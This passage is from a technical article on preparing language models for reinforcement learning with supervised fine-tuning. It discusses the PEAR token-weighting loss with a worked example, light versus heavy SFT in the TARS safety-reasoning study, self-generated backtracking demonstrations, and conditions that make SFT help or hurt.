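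Pass@k may also be less reliable when the checkpoints were trained with different loss functions. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT objectives on logic puzzles and found that their ranking by pass@k with a large $k$ did not always match their ranking after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an objective that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability gave the best score after SFT and the worst after RL.

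### Weighting demonstrations by their continuations

Zhang and colleagues attribute these reversals to a mismatch between the demonstrations, which another model or a person wrote, and the model's own rollouts in RL. A correct demonstration may depend on a sequence of steps that the model would almost never follow. SFT then trains the model to begin a solution that it will not complete.

Their remedy, PEAR, reduces the weight of a token when the rest of the demonstration is unlikely for the model in training. For a demonstration of $T$ tokens, the loss is

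$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PEAR}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

with weights

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that generated the demonstrations, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $\gamma=0.999$ slightly reduces the weight of tokens followed by a long continuation. Training treats each token's weight as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the token weights.

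In a demonstration of three tokens, A, B and C, the source model might give B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.8, while the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If we ignore $\gamma$, C has a weight of 1 because nothing follows it, B has a weight of $0.4/0.8=0.5$, and A has a weight of $(0.3/0.9)\times(0.4/0.8)\approx0.17$. PEAR therefore trains least on A, because the model in training is much less likely than the source model to follow it with B and C.

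Multiplying the ratios of thousands of tokens can produce an extremely large or small number, so the researchers limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. One surprising token then has little effect, but 50 in a row cut an earlier token's weight to about 2%.

PEAR differs in this respect from Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token by its own probability. Zhang and colleagues compared the two, and PEAR did better after RL. They also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone. Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics accuracy after GRPO was 36% with ordinary SFT, 30% with this one-token version and 41% with PEAR.

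The next table shows results for four Qwen3 base models after GRPO. In the puzzle experiment, SFT and RL used different collections of puzzles.

| Model size | Puzzles, no SFT | Puzzles, ordinary SFT | Puzzles, PEAR | Mathematics, ordinary SFT | Mathematics, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 9% | 12% |
| 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% | 23% | 26% |
| 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% | 39% | 44% |
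| 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 36% | 41% |

The paper's headline gain is larger: pass@8 on AIME 2025 rose from 5% to 35%. That result comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1. The model solved 36% of MATH500 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, compared with 72% for PEAR. DeepSeek had reported 83.9% before either treatment. Test settings may differ, but PEAR seems to have prevented part of a loss here instead of adding ability. The gains of three to five points in the mathematics columns are a better guide to its usual effect.

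PEAR needs the source model's probabilities for every token, which developers may not have if the demonstrations come from a closed model or a person. They can use another model's probabilities instead. On logic puzzles, probabilities from Qwen3-32B worked about as well as those from Qwen3-8B, which had written the demonstrations.

In their survey of SFT methods, Yu and colleagues describe a wider trend towards weighting tokens to prepare the model for later RL. Some of these methods raise the probability of the demonstrated token but keep the relative probabilities of the alternatives unchanged, so that RL can still sample them.

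### Lighter training and self-generated examples

A simpler approach is to do less SFT. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* with TARS, a method that trains a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before answering. They first fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1, with up to four different answers to each prompt. They then used GRPO to reward safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

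Kim and colleagues compared a light SFT stage of three epochs with a heavy one of six epochs at roughly three times the learning rate. After RL, the models that began with light SFT offered a better choice of trade-offs between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests that sound suspicious. They attribute this to the greater variety they found in the light checkpoint's samples. The evidence is one comparison with one small model, in which the number of epochs and the learning rate changed together, and no run applied the same RL without SFT.

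Early stopping worked in TARS but failed in POPE, probably because the models started with different reasoning abilities. The TARS base model could not yet reason at length, so even an imperfect imitation of R1 gave RL something to improve. The POPE model already had its own way of reasoning, and brief training on human solutions disrupted it without replacing it.

Another approach is to train the model on demonstrations it generates itself, which removes most of the mismatch that PEAR corrects. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested short self-generated solutions as a warm-up for RL on eight kinds of problem, including Sudoku and the number game Countdown. The warm-up improved moderately on RL alone, but the benefit shrank as the problems became harder.

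The researchers then built demonstrations with different amounts of backtracking, in which the solver abandons a failed attempt and tries another. Harder problems with more possibilities to search needed demonstrations with more backtracking. A model that rarely backtracks is unlikely to write such demonstrations, so its own solutions may be easy to imitate but omit backtracking, the skill it most needs.

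### Conditions that separate help from harm

The base model's strength on the particular task matters. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, SFT usually lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's final mathematics score, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it raised the same model's puzzle score from 8.0% to 49.5%. The model was already good at mathematics and very poor at the puzzles. The base model also mattered in DeepSeek's work, where RL alone brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 47.0% on AIME 2024, far below R1-Zero, while SFT on answers from R1 brought it to 72.6%. Before any training, a developer can check how strong the base model is on a task by sampling several answers to each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one correct answer.

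The best demonstrations are close enough to the model's own reasoning for it to continue them, but also contain something new. Chen and colleagues damaged their models by selecting the most surprising examples. Kang and colleagues found the opposite problem, that the shortest examples were closest to what the model would have written and gave it little to build on during RL. Variety has a separate effect. Using the model's own completions did not prevent entropy collapse in POPE, whereas Kang and colleagues got their best Qwen3 result with a mixture of long and short solutions. Training on a narrow dataset whose answers all follow one template is therefore particularly risky.

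The useful number of SFT epochs before RL depends on the model and the data, as the recovery window did in the card game. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes through half the data led to a better final model than one pass through all of it, but further passes eventually reduced the benefit of RL. Developers can use held-out loss and pass@k to get some warning that SFT has gone past the useful range, and checking these takes far less compute than a full RL run from every checkpoint.

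SFT can be poor preparation for RL when the training problems are either too easy or too hard for the base model. When the model already solves a fair share of them, SFT adds little and can do harm. When it solves almost none, RL needs help, but the hardest problems also have solutions least like anything the model would write. SFT is most useful between these extremes, on tasks that the model cannot yet do but whose demonstrations it can learn to continue. On harder problems, placing part of a solution in the prompt, as POPE does, can work better than training the model to reproduce it.
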